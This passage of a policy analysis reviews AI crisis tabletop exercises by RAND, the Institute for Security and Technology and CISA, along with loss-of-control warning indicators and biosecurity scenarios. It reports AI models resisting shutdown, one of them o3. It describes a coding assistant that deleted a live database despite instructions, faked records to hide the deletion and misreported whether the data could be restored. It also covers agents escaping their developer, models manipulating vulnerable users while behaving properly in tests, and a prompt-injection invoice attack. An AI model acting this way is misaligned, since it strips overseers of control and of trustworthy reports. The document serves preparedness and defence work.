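Besides the playbook for defensive AI, Smith and colleagues list four others that players wanted:

- **Public messaging:** what to tell people about the danger and how they can help.
- **Diplomacy:** how to arrange international cooperation quickly, whoever the attacker is.
- **Targeted shutdown:** how to disconnect vulnerable infrastructure without catastrophic effects on residents.
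- **Rules of engagement:** how officials and the armed forces should deal with an autonomous opponent that exists mainly in computer networks.

Players disagreed most clearly about what to tell the public. In the two runs that discussed it, some players wanted civilians to help as in a civil defence campaign, even by destroying dangerous machines. Others warned that vigilantes could make the damage worse by smashing equipment the country needed. Neither group of players reached a consensus. The second view seems stronger, because the public usually can't tell an infected robot from a healthy one. A message could instead ask people to switch off or disconnect particular models and stay away from them, which would do some of the same good and be much easier to reverse.

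### How far the scenario produced the findings

The script prompted the discussion of shutdowns as well as the call for attribution. Shutting down digital systems was already among the options in turn 1, so it isn't surprising that every group discussed how to do it. The problems players found are better evidence, because foreign manufacturers, hijacked switches and missing inventories would complicate a shutdown in any scenario.

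Every group also learns in turn 2 that suspicion of China was misplaced, which makes cooperation look wiser in hindsight. If the government had confirmed that China ordered the attack, players might have regretted sharing information about American networks and been less keen on a back channel. RAND could keep turn 1 unchanged and give different groups different culprits in turn 2. Advice that looked good whoever the culprit was would much better deserve to be called no-regret.

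Players didn't have to act in turn 2 while still unsure what was behind the attack, either. The government confirmed the cause, although a week earlier it couldn't attribute the attack at all. In a real crisis, intelligence agencies might disagree for months, and one might have only moderate confidence that a rogue AI was responsible. Cooperation with China would be much harder to defend in a cabinet meeting if the evidence were that uncertain.

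The format's assumption that known vulnerabilities stay the same also mattered, because the scenario gave the agents the ability to take over systems worldwide without improving defences. If the same progress in AI had also helped companies find and repair flaws, the agents might have spread more slowly.

Many players thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, which Smith and colleagues attribute mainly to how far the agents had spread in the scenario. The most capable AI models need powerful specialised chips, which a delivery robot or a water pump doesn't have. Agents running such models would have to operate from data centres and send commands to the machines, so defenders could search for a limited number of sites and cut those connections. If smaller models running on ordinary computers could do the same work, defenders might have millions of places to search,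 and isolating data centres would achieve much less.

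## Exercises that begin inside an AI company: a frontier system escapes its developer

In Robot Insurgency, people are already dead when the players hear of the crisis, and by turn 2 the agents have spread around the world. Other exercises start earlier, when something may have gone wrong at the company that built the system. Most of the system probably still runs on that company's computers then, so a shutdown has a better chance of working. But officials know less, because the company holds nearly all the evidence and may not be sure what has happened.

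Researchers differ over how severe an incident must be to count as a loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, uses the term when a system has gone so far beyond its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, limit or reverse the results. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts cases by severity. A bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain, while a strict one is permanent and ends in human extinction. Exercises on emergency response are about bounded cases and how to keep them from getting worse, because nobody would be left to carry out a plan after extinction.

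### The Institute for Security and Technology's simulation

On 8 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology ran a crisis simulation in Washington, alongside a symposium on emerging technologies at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies. The symposium brought together people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. Mariami Tkeshelashvili and Jennifer Tang of the Institute hosted the simulation. The Institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) described it five weeks later.

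Participants first went through the Institute's research on malicious use of AI, system failures and cybersecurity. They then received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI developer. Later, they saw signs of foreign interference and weak points in infrastructure, and learned that China might have discovered AGI. Some participants played US agencies, such as the State Department and the CIA, and others played foreign actors, including China.

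The later developments make the first one harder to interpret. Suppose the company's model has sent data to an outside computer. If the model has malfunctioned, engineers will want to stop it at once. But if a foreign spy is stealing the data, counterintelligence officers may want to watch the connection for a while to find out who is receiving it. The company and the CIA could therefore have good reasons for wanting opposite responses.

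News of a possible Chinese AGI can also make officials reluctant to switch off a leading American model, even though that model may be the one out of control. An official who believes China has AGI will fear falling behind, as players in Two Moonshots did.

The teams struggled to verify the intelligence, choose a proportionate response and decide how to contain the system. They also debated the ethical and legal limits of what national security agencies could do. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". He added that it seemed impossible to write a plan that would cover every threat. He is probably right, but a government can settle whom a company should call and who may stop its system without a complete plan, because those decisions come up in almost any version of the crisis.

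The Institute concluded that existing methods of crisis response may not cope with threats from AI, which can develop quickly and be hard to interpret. This is plausible, but the designers put the ambiguity into the scenario, so even a team with an excellent plan might have struggled. The Institute's account also omits the number of participants and the teams' decisions. It would have been especially useful to know how the Chinese team responded to an American company's possible accident, even if its players weren't Chinese officials, because RAND's Day After exercises have no Chinese side.

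### RAND's Remote Control and four other scenarios

RAND's 2026 report on loss of control combines 26 games that RAND held between June 2025 and February 2026. Each game used one of five scenarios: Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, Business and Civil Society, European Energy, and Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula.

Judging by the titles, only Remote Control is mainly about losing control of a system. Its players, like those in the other Infinite Potential games, face a future in which AGI has advanced faster than governance, and they work out an immediate and a longer-term response. Cyber Surprise touches on loss of control because an escaped Chinese system is one of three possible culprits. Business and Civil Society is about economic and social disruption, and the two energy scenarios presumably start from power supplies and regional politics.

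The 26 games averaged about five per scenario, so only a fraction of them provide evidence on loss of control itself. If Remote Control was played about five times, with groups of RAND's usual size, between 50 and 80 people took part in it.

RAND presents the findings as help for a period when "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse", and introduces its report on economic and societal impacts with the same words. A need that players raise in all of these different crises is unlikely to come from a quirk of one script. But combining the crises also favours general needs over those specific to an escape. For example, a group worried about unemployment has little reason to ask how a company's night shift should stop a model.

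In the Business and Civil Society games and a related set of games about an economic crisis, players repeatedly worried that a few companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight. RAND's report on economic and societal impacts recommends that the government learn to evaluate frontier systems without relying on developers' own reports. It also recommends playbooks for dealing with dominant AI firms, with measures ranging from information sharing to emergency intervention.

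In Two Moonshots, such checks would have guarded against a company exaggerating what its model could do, whereas a company that may have lost control of a model is more likely to play down the problem. The same government testers could examine both kinds of claim, so the two scenarios together make a stronger case for employing them than either does alone.

### What officials and the company have to decide

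**When the developer must tell the government.** A reporting rule has to define what companies must report, because officials would get too many false alarms if companies reported every odd result. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes behaviour contrary to human instruction and operation beyond a system's intended scope. If a reporting duty used that definition, companies might have to report many minor failures. The Institute's definition would produce far fewer reports, but they would come after the operator could no longer reverse the damage.

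A company could instead send a short confidential notice within hours of suspecting an escape and a full report later. Speed matters because an escaped system may spread. If it controlled ten machines and doubled that number every six hours, it would control 160 after a day and about 41,000 after three days. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report. Any such deadline starts only when the company notices the problem. OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July 2026, six days after its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face had ended, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

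**Who may order a shutdown.** The developer can act fastest and knows the system best, but it doesn't bear all the losses from a wrong decision. Suppose a day's pause would cost the company $50 million, and there is a 1% chance that a real escape is under way and the pause would prevent $20 billion of damage. The expected damage prevented is $200 million, four times the cost of the pause. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the pause saves it an expected $20 million, which is less than the pause costs, so it has a financial reason to keep the system running.

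That is a good argument for giving the government the power to order shutdowns, as the AI Kill Switch Act would. But a government order alone would often be too slow, since officials would first have to learn of the problem and understand it. It would make more sense to let the company's staff on duty stop a system without asking an executive, and to require an outside check before the company restarts it. Restarting should be harder than stopping because a mistaken restart could let the system spread, whereas a mistaken pause only costs some money.

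**Whether to trust the developer's account.** Even an honest company may be wrong. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a system has escaped. Suppose also that the company would always say the system was under control if it was, and would say so half the time if it had escaped, either because it hadn't noticed or because it hoped to fix the problem quietly. The company's assurance should then lower the officials' estimate only to about 18%. If independent inspectors would miss one escape in ten and never raise a false alarm, an all-clear from them should lower the estimate from 30% to about 4%. The government would have to arrange access for the inspectors in advance.

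**When to warn other states.** Once copies of the system may have reached computers abroad, the people who run those computers need to know what to look for. Warning them is awkward in the Institute's scenario because the state that most needs a warning might also be behind the foreign interference, and its leaders might suspect that the accident was a cover story for an American cyberattack. One option is to share a technical description that helps defenders find the system without revealing how the developer built it. Such a description would give a hostile government fewer advantages and could go to many countries at once.

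**What to tell the public.** Customers who have given the model access to their email or company networks should hear first, with precise instructions for withdrawing that access. Most other people can do nothing about the crisis early on, so a vague announcement would mainly frighten them. They also have a claim to know, but officials could reasonably wait a few hours until they can say which systems are affected. Waiting much longer would be risky, because thousands of customers are unlikely to keep a secret, and people who learn of the problem from a leak will have less reason to believe later reassurances.

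Officials could settle much of this in advance. In his RAND interview about *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre gave loss of control as an example of a contingency the US government should have plans for. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments and developers also foster robust safety cultures and build systems to be secure from the start. Of these measures, a safety culture most directly affects whether a suspected escape gets reported, because the first person to suspect one will probably be an engineer who has to choose whether to tell a manager.

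### From an exercise to a list of warning signs

The Institute moved from exercises to planning in less than a year. In April 2025, members of its working group on AI risk suspected that developers and researchers were focused on the technical details of loss of control while policymakers barely knew what the term meant. The Institute ran two tabletop exercises to test this suspicion and concluded that it was correct. It also interviewed researchers and engineers, and held four closed meetings between April and October with AI companies, safety organisations, academics and policy specialists. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published the resulting report in February 2026, with funding from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

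They borrowed a method called indications and warning, which American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to spot preparations for a missile launch or a troop movement. An indicator is a behaviour that analysts have decided to watch for. An indication is evidence that it is actually happening. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators for AI:

| Indicator | What the system does |
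|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursues goals of its own while appearing to follow its instructions |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people, or works with other AI systems to get around human control |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs by misstating or omitting important information |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Seeks access, data or human help beyond what its operator has allowed |
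| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less truthful or less safe while in use |

Goal misgeneralisation is easiest to see in a simple video game. Researchers trained an AI agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and kept going right. It had learned to reach the end of the level, which during training had looked the same as learning to collect the coin.

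Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found evidence for all seven indicators, though some of it is much stronger than the rest. They cite tests by Palisade Research, a safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 model interfered with its own shutdown in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions reduced such behaviour but didn't eliminate it in some models. These results are directly relevant to whether a shutdown order would work. They also cite an analysis that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated code files, and they count these flaws as goal misgeneralisation. Human programmers write insecure code too, so the flaws alone are weak evidence that people are losing control of AI.

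The report also defines warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, indications appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 covers consistent patterns across different uses. By level 5, controls have failed and the harm is widespread.

The scale would be hard to apply, because two careful officials could rate the same incident two levels apart. In one of the report's own cases, from 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the deletion, and wrongly told its operator that the data could not be restored. People discovered the problem and contained it quickly. As an isolated incident, the case belongs at level 2. But the description of level 4 lists widespread incidents, three or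 more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues link this case to deception, self-preservation and scheming, so it meets every level 4 condition except being widespread. They take no position on which level the world had reached.

The report also doesn't assign monitoring to any government body, though the Institute plans to continue its own. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* about the report, Verma said that policymakers don't need to know the technical details but should ask about critical information. She hopes the levels will help them see when to pause, assess the situation and intervene.

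Those questions are useful only if someone has the evidence to answer them. Cold War analysts could photograph a rival's missile sites without its consent, but the evidence for the AI indicators is mostly in private hands. It includes gaps in a model's recorded reasoning, unexpected network connections and unusual requests for permissions, nearly all of which appear in records held by developers or their customers. To use the list, a government would need either a law requiring companies to report such signs or its own staff with access to the records.

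Testing a model before release would not be enough either. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe research in which models learned to manipulate vulnerable users, even when these were only 2% of all users, while behaving properly with everyone else. A test with 50 randomly chosen users would have about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including no vulnerable ones. The Institute's working group therefore wants developers to keep monitoring models after release.

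The researchers acknowledge that by level 4 a dangerous system may already be widely used, and that AI may act too fast for people to respond. The useful decisions therefore have to be made at levels 2 and 3, but the report doesn't specify what anyone should do at each level and leaves mitigation to later publications. Huang had felt the lack of a manual for responding to a crisis, but the Institute has so far produced only a way to notice one. In its next exercise, it could give several teams the same evidence and the warning scale, then check whether they choose the same level and ask what they think it requires.

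## The US cybersecurity agency's AI incident exercises and the playbook they produced

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and civilian agencies defend their networks, published a manual for AI incidents, the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, three months before Peter Huang complained in April 2025 about the lack of one. His complaint was still fair, because the playbook deals with people who attack AI systems or use them in attacks. It would have been little help to a company whose own model had escaped. But CISA got further than most organisers of AI exercises, since its players' discussions produced a procedure that companies can follow.

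### Two exercises in 2024

CISA ran its exercises through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership with private companies that Congress authorised in 2021. The first exercise took place on 13 June 2024, according to MeriTalk. It lasted four hours and brought more than 50 experts to a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. CISA called it the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents.

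CISA named 13 of the companies that took part, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and several specialists in AI security. Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the list, though it ends with "other leading technology firms". The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice also took part. Many of the players were probably rehearsing their own jobs, whereas RAND's analysts mostly played cabinet members.

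Participants worked through how their organisations would share information and respond together to a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system. A Palo Alto Networks executive described the incident as "the compromise of a critical AI system", but CISA did not disclose the details at the time, which Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) described as standard practice. CISA has since made the first scenario available for others to use.

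Clayton Romans, an associate director at CISA, told Axios that the simulated incident involved the "threats we are seeing now". It is easier to write a procedure for a present-day incident than for one of RAND's future crises, because companies already know which staff and records they would need. However, the procedure may soon be out of date.

The second exercise took place in September 2024 in San Francisco, at Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models. It simulated an incident in financial services. Banks are a good test because they often use AI models that other companies built and run. A bank might notice a strange payment while the developer holds the records that explain it, so neither could work out what had happened without the other.

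CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists four aims for the two exercises: to find opportunities for sharing information, examine how companies respond to a multistage AI incident, identify weaknesses in their plans and the government's, and assess what American and foreign partners need from one another. In a multistage incident, each step may look harmless to the organisation that sees it. A developer might notice an unusual series of queries, and a customer might notice a small change in the model's answers a week later, but only someone who hears from both is likely to connect the two.

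The first exercise gave CISA material for the playbook. In the second, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tested a draft of it. About 150 specialists took part across the two exercises, so roughly 100 must have attended the second.

The influence of either exercise is hard to trace further. CISA published an after-action report on *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), a large cyber exercise, but its page on the AI exercises offers only the first scenario. The participants quoted in CISA's press releases are all positive and mention no problems. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether CISA changed a passage in the playbook because a bank found it unworkable, which would be the most useful thing to know about the second exercise.

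### How an AI incident differs from an ordinary breach

CISA's working definition of an AI incident is any cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system. This includes conventional incidents that any security team would know how to handle, such as someone stealing the password to a chatbot's control panel. CISA also wanted to learn about less conventional ones.

In an ordinary breach, someone gets into a computer or a file without permission, and investigators look for how they got in. An attacker may not need to break into an AI system. In a prompt injection, for example, the system reads instructions the attacker has hidden. Nobody has stolen a password, and every computer has done what its owner set it up to do. An attacker could also tamper with a model's training data months before the model does any harm.

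Investigators therefore need evidence they would not usually collect, such as the version of the model, its instructions, the material it read and the tools it could use. They may also have trouble reproducing the problem, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If an attack works 30% of the time, an engineer who tries it once has a 70% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but ten attempts give about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of seeing it work at least once. Reports should give the number of attempts as well as the result.

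Flaws in AI models can also be harder to repair. A software company can often fix an ordinary flaw by changing a few lines of code and sending out an update, but a model's developer may have to retrain it or filter its inputs and outputs, and neither is certain to work. Meanwhile, the model's other customers are probably exposed to the same attack, so an early warning is especially valuable.

### What companies share under the playbook

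CISA wrote the playbook for AI providers, developers and adopters (organisations that use AI). According to CISA, it guides JCDC partners on how to share information about incidents and vulnerabilities, and explains what CISA may do with that information. Sharing is voluntary, and a vulnerability is worth reporting even if nobody has exploited it yet.

The government gains most from combining reports. Tatyana Bolton, who heads a coalition of companies that protect industrial control systems, said in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) that shared information lets the government spot large campaigns across several industries. CISA and the FBI can then warn other potential victims.

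How well voluntary reporting works depends on how many companies report. Suppose an attacker targets 40 companies, each decides independently whether to report, and CISA needs at least two reports to notice a pattern. If each company has a 10% chance of reporting, CISA has about a 92% chance of getting enough reports. If each has a 2% chance, that falls to about 19%. If the attacker targets only five companies and each has a 10% chance of reporting, it is about 8%. A voluntary system can therefore work well against widespread attacks even if most victims don't report, but it will miss many attacks on only a few companies.

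Companies also want to control who sees their reports. They can do this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels in common use among cyber defenders:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients of the organisation who need to know |
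| TLP:GREEN | The wider professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The sender chooses the label, and recipients have to ask before sharing the information more widely. If a cautious lawyer marks everything red, CISA cannot use the report to warn anyone. A company can avoid this problem by sending two versions, a detailed one for CISA and a shorter one that omits the company's name.

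The labels are only a convention, and legal protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency. The law covers "cyber threat indicators", which are roughly technical descriptions of an attack or a flaw, and "defensive measures" against them. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) summarises the protections. Companies that share such information with one another do not risk antitrust liability for doing so, and the public can't obtain it through freedom of information requests. Companies also keep trade secret protection and legal privilege for what they share, and federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity.

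These protections cover only the sharing of information, so customers who lost money in an attack can still sue the bank that reported it. The information must also qualify under the law, and the company must share it as the law requires.

### One fictional report

Suppose a bank uses an AI assistant to read invoices and prepare payments for business customers. One morning an employee notices a payment prepared for an account nobody recognises. If everyone cooperates, the case could go like this:

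1. The bank stops the assistant from preparing payments. It saves the invoice, the assistant's instructions, the model's version number and a record of what the assistant did.
2. Engineers give the same invoice to an isolated copy of the assistant 20 times, and it prepares the wrong payment six times. They find instructions hidden in the invoice.
3. The bank removes its customer's personal details, marks the report TLP:AMBER and sends it to CISA and the model's developer. It describes the attack, the affected system, the tests and the measures that stopped it. It doesn't know who was responsible, so it leaves that open.
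4. CISA finds a similar report from an insurer and contacts the developer, which confirms that other customers are exposed.
5. With the bank's permission, CISA sends other financial companies an anonymous version marked TLP:GREEN. The developer improves its filters, and CISA then publishes a general warning.

The process could easily stop at the third step. Suppose the report takes $10,000 of staff time and the bank expects CISA's advice to be worth $20,000. If its lawyers also see a 1% chance that sharing the information will lead to a $3 million lawsuit, the expected legal cost is $30,000, and the bank would lose $20,000 on average by reporting. If the law removed that risk, the bank would expect to gain $10,000 by reporting.

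The warning might save other banks $1 million, but the first bank does not count those savings when deciding whether to report. If the advice were worth only $5,000 to the bank, it would have a financial reason to stay silent even with full legal protection. This is the main argument for requiring companies to report. The argument against is that a company required to report may disclose only the legal minimum, while one that reports by choice is more likely to answer CISA's follow-up questions. Requiring reports of the most serious incidents and leaving the rest voluntary would keep some of the advantages of each approach.

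### When there is no attacker

Suppose the engineers find no hidden instructions, and the assistant prepared the payment because it had wrongly concluded that this would finish its task. The bank could still tell CISA, and other customers of the developer would benefit from a warning. But CISA would have no attacker or campaign to trace, and the bank's lawyers might doubt that the report counted as a cyber threat indicator.

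The playbook would be even less useful if a developer's model copied itself onto outside computers, because CISA did not plan for a system that acts on its own. It would help the victims more. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face faced an intrusion much like any other, the kind of event the playbook was written for.

It was reasonable for CISA to write a narrow plan. Its job is cyber defence, and companies are more likely to use a short procedure for familiar attacks than a long one for every possible AI emergency. But officials should not count it as a plan for loss of control.

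### Fewer people to answer the phone

Jen Easterly, CISA's director when the playbook came out in January 2025, promised regular updates, but the agency then lost many of the people who could have written them. About 1,000 staff, nearly a third of the workforce, left in the first months of President Trump's second term, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. Almost all of CISA's senior officials had left by then, according to an internal memo.

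These losses probably hurt a voluntary scheme more than a compulsory one, because a company that doesn't have to report is more likely to do so if it knows and trusts the person who receives the report. Members of both parties criticized the cuts. Don Bacon, a Republican who chairs a House subcommittee on cyber issues, said in MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats* that the administration had "weakened CISA" and that Congress should be expanding it.

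The administration has since changed course. In late November 2026, the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles and expected to add more than 400 others in the coming months. Even if nobody else leaves, CISA would then still have about 400 fewer people than in January 2025. New staff will also need time to get to know the companies.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to CISA's general playbooks for cyber incidents at federal agencies, which are separate from the playbook the exercises produced. It also called for agencies' security chiefs to consult their chief AI officers on incident response. The plan proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, through which critical industries would share information about threats to AI security. The centre would overlap with JCDC's work on AI, so companies would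 need to know which to contact first.

### Later exercises, including in finance

The financial sector has its own body for sharing warnings, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC). A month after CISA's exercise in San Francisco, FS-ISAC (2024) invited members to a half-day exercise in which an attacker uses deepfakes and trading algorithms to convince people that the financial system is unsafe. The attacker might want revenge for sanctions or hope to profit from falling share prices.

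In that scenario the attacker can harm a healthy bank without breaking into it. If enough customers believe a fake video and withdraw their money, the bank can run short of cash, and the false claim starts to come true. FS-ISAC invited staff who work on liquidity and brand reputation as well as AI. In such a crisis, the bank would have to find cash and persuade customers that the video was fake, both within hours. CISA's playbook would help less here because the most urgent task is to calm the public, though the bank could still report how the attacker spread the videos.

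The US Army has used AI exercises partly to find products. On 27 April 2026 it brought 14 senior security executives to the Pentagon. Their companies included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palo Alto Networks, which had all taken part in the Reston exercise. In the scenario, an adversary uses AI to attack Army networks continuously during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific, faster than human defenders can respond. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, the Army's own account on EIN Presswire, describes a search for existing AI tools that the Army could test within 30 to 90 days.

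Companies that sell AI tools know a lot about what those tools can do, but they have an interest in concluding that the Army needs more of them. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said he came away with 19 points for improvement, none of which was a specific product. That is mildly reassuring, though the Army has not published them.

Federal agencies' security chiefs planned an exercise on AI-enabled cyberattacks for early November 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Acting Federal CISO Michael Duffy Sets 4 Cyber Priorities*. It was to be their second governmentwide exercise and would test how well the agencies respond together. The heads of the agencies' security operations centres, which monitor networks day to day, were also due to attend.

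In October 2026 CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency was about to launch tabletop recovery exercises for operators of critical infrastructure, MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises* reported. Operators would practise isolating compromised systems and restoring essential services. These exercises aren't specifically about AI, but the players in Robot Insurgency also faced the problems of isolating systems and keeping essential services running.

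### The information-sharing law in 2025 and 2026

The legal protection on which the playbook relies has been unreliable since the playbook came out. Congress gave the 2015 law a ten-year life and has since kept it going with short extensions:

- **30 September 2025:** the law expired as a government shutdown began.
- **12 November 2025:** Congress revived it until 30 January 2026.
- **3 February 2026:** after a second lapse, of a few days, President Trump signed an extension to 30 September. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) notes that it applied retroactively to the original expiry date.
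- **September 2026:** Congress extended the law to 11 December as part of a temporary funding bill.

Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* notes that the February extension changed only the expiry date. The law therefore still uses its 2015 definitions, written when few companies had to worry about attackers hiding instructions for AI systems in documents such as invoices.

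The lapses may have done less harm than their critics feared. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* found that the gap in autumn 2025 appeared to have had a limited effect on sharing. Companies may have kept sharing out of habit, or because they expected Congress to restore the protections, which the February extension did retroactively. A lapse could reduce reporting about AI systems more, because fewer companies routinely make such reports and their lawyers have less experience with them.

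Wiley Rein, a law firm that advises large companies, says the law strengthened the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted American telecommunications networks. Companies and the FBI worked together to contain the group and shared information with 80 other countries. Some of that cooperation might have happened without the law, but phone companies would have had more reason to hesitate.

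A newer AI programme, Gold Eagle, also depends on the law. It is a clearinghouse run by the US Treasury in which companies and government agencies work together to find and repair software vulnerabilities quickly. It needs companies to disclose unrepaired flaws, which few would do if a competitor or a plaintiff could obtain the list. In July 2026 several industry associations wrote that the administration had made clear the programme would be "fundamentally at risk" without the law's protections. The associations were lobbying for an extension of the law, so they had a reason to stress the danger.

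A longer-term proposal, Section 1706 of the House's annual defence bill, would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. It would also require the government to keep the ability to share threat information in real time. The definition could settle whether a report about a misbehaving model qualifies for protection, but if it is poorly written, it could exclude the cases that most need protection.

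Thirty-five business associations support the section. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked long-term renewal because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech. A Senate vote to begin debating the defence bill failed in July, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain after Democrats won both chambers in November.

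At the beginning of December 2026, the law was still due to expire on the 11th, along with the government's funding. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reported that negotiators were discussing about three more months of temporary funding, into late March. Earlier funding bills had also extended the law, so another extension seemed more likely than a long lapse, but Congress had not yet agreed to one.

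## Biosecurity exercises with an AI-assisted threat

Health and security organisations ran exercises on engineered pandemics for years before they included AI in the scenarios. RAND instead started with AI and added a pandemic exercise, Viral Uplift, to its Day After AGI series. Specialists use "uplift" to mean how much AI improves a person's ability to do something harmful.

In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire biological weapons of the same kind. Shenk and colleagues describe ten runs with a total of 119 players, who were senior government officials, analysts and subject specialists.

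The pandemic and the race can require opposite measures. Sharing everything known about the virus would help laboratories abroad develop a vaccine, but it might also help the governments and groups that want a weapon. A cabinet could make the race worse by treating the crisis only as a health emergency, or delay the vaccine by treating it only as a security threat.

### What the players disagreed about

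Players debated whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. A force multiplier would help people who can already make a biological weapon do so faster or better, while a game changer might put weapons within reach of people who could never have made one, or make possible diseases that nobody could have designed before. Intelligence agencies can deal with a force multiplier largely by monitoring the states and groups they already watch, but a game changer would be much harder to deal with because the new attackers could be people they had never heard of.

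This also affects the dispute over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular actors. An article summarised by the Center for Global Security Research (2026), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, argues that the United States should focus on a few capable and motivated states because, although AI can lower some barriers, testing and delivery are still the biggest practical obstacles. This is a good argument about deliberate attacks, but it applies less well to the accident in Viral Uplift, since a contagious virus that escapes from a laboratory needs no delivery system.

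Restricting models has limits, because a state can train its own and nobody can recall an open-weight model. But restrictions can help investigators find dangerous actors. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which foreign scientists had tried to get its Claude model to help them enhance pathogens. The company refused and closed their accounts, but noted that their motives may not have been sinister, according to Mother Jones' *How the author of a bestselling book on biological war feels* (2026). A company that sees such requests can tell the authorities whom to look at, though they would still have to distinguish a weapons programme from vaccine research.

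RAND's biosecurity researchers have since chosen to do both. Their August 2026 report, described in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), lists nine strategies against a range of actors who might use AI to make a biological weapon. The approach is layered, so if one layer fails, another may still stop the attacker. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, discusses this approach in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026).

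Players in Viral Uplift also disagreed about which acts a deterrent threat should cover and how severe the response should be. If the United States responds only after someone releases a weapon, it may be too late. Threatening to do so also wouldn't have prevented the pandemic in the exercise, because nobody meant to start it. If the United States responds when someone acquires the means to make a weapon, it has to tell a weapons laboratory from a medical one, and both may use the same equipment and AI models. A threat could still make accidents somewhat less likely by giving governments a reason to supervise risky work.

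Deterrence also requires finding the culprit, and AI may help with that. FP Analytics' *Fighting ‘Smart’ Pandemics* (2024) describes a 2018 study in which researchers trained an AI network to match engineered DNA to its source, using sequences from 2,230 laboratories. The network's first guess was correct 48% of the time, and its top ten guesses included the right laboratory 70% of the time. This would narrow an investigation considerably, but a government that retaliated against the top guess would target the wrong laboratory slightly more than half the time. A secret laboratory might not be in the data, and a genome designed by AI might show fewer of its makers' habits.

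The remaining dispute was about how much security rules would hinder science and business. A model that can help design a virus may also help develop a treatment, so strict rules could delay medicines as well as weapons. Companies may also worry about losing customers to suppliers in countries with looser rules. This is less of a concern for synthetic DNA than it might be for AI models, because the United States accounts for about 40% of the global synthetic biology market. FP Analytics therefore expects foreign suppliers to have strong reasons to follow American screening rules.

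### Why players put early warning first

Players identified better biological surveillance and early warning as the capability the government most needed. These systems look for signs of a new disease in patients, wastewater or the air.

Early warning probably came first partly because it works against a virus whether it comes from a state, a terrorist group, a careless laboratory or nature. It also places few limits on researchers and doesn't depend on any agreement about AI models.

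Early information is also valuable because epidemics can grow exponentially. If cases double every ten days, a country that notices an outbreak 30 days sooner has an eighth as many cases. Health workers might manage to trace the contacts of 500 patients but not those of 4,000.

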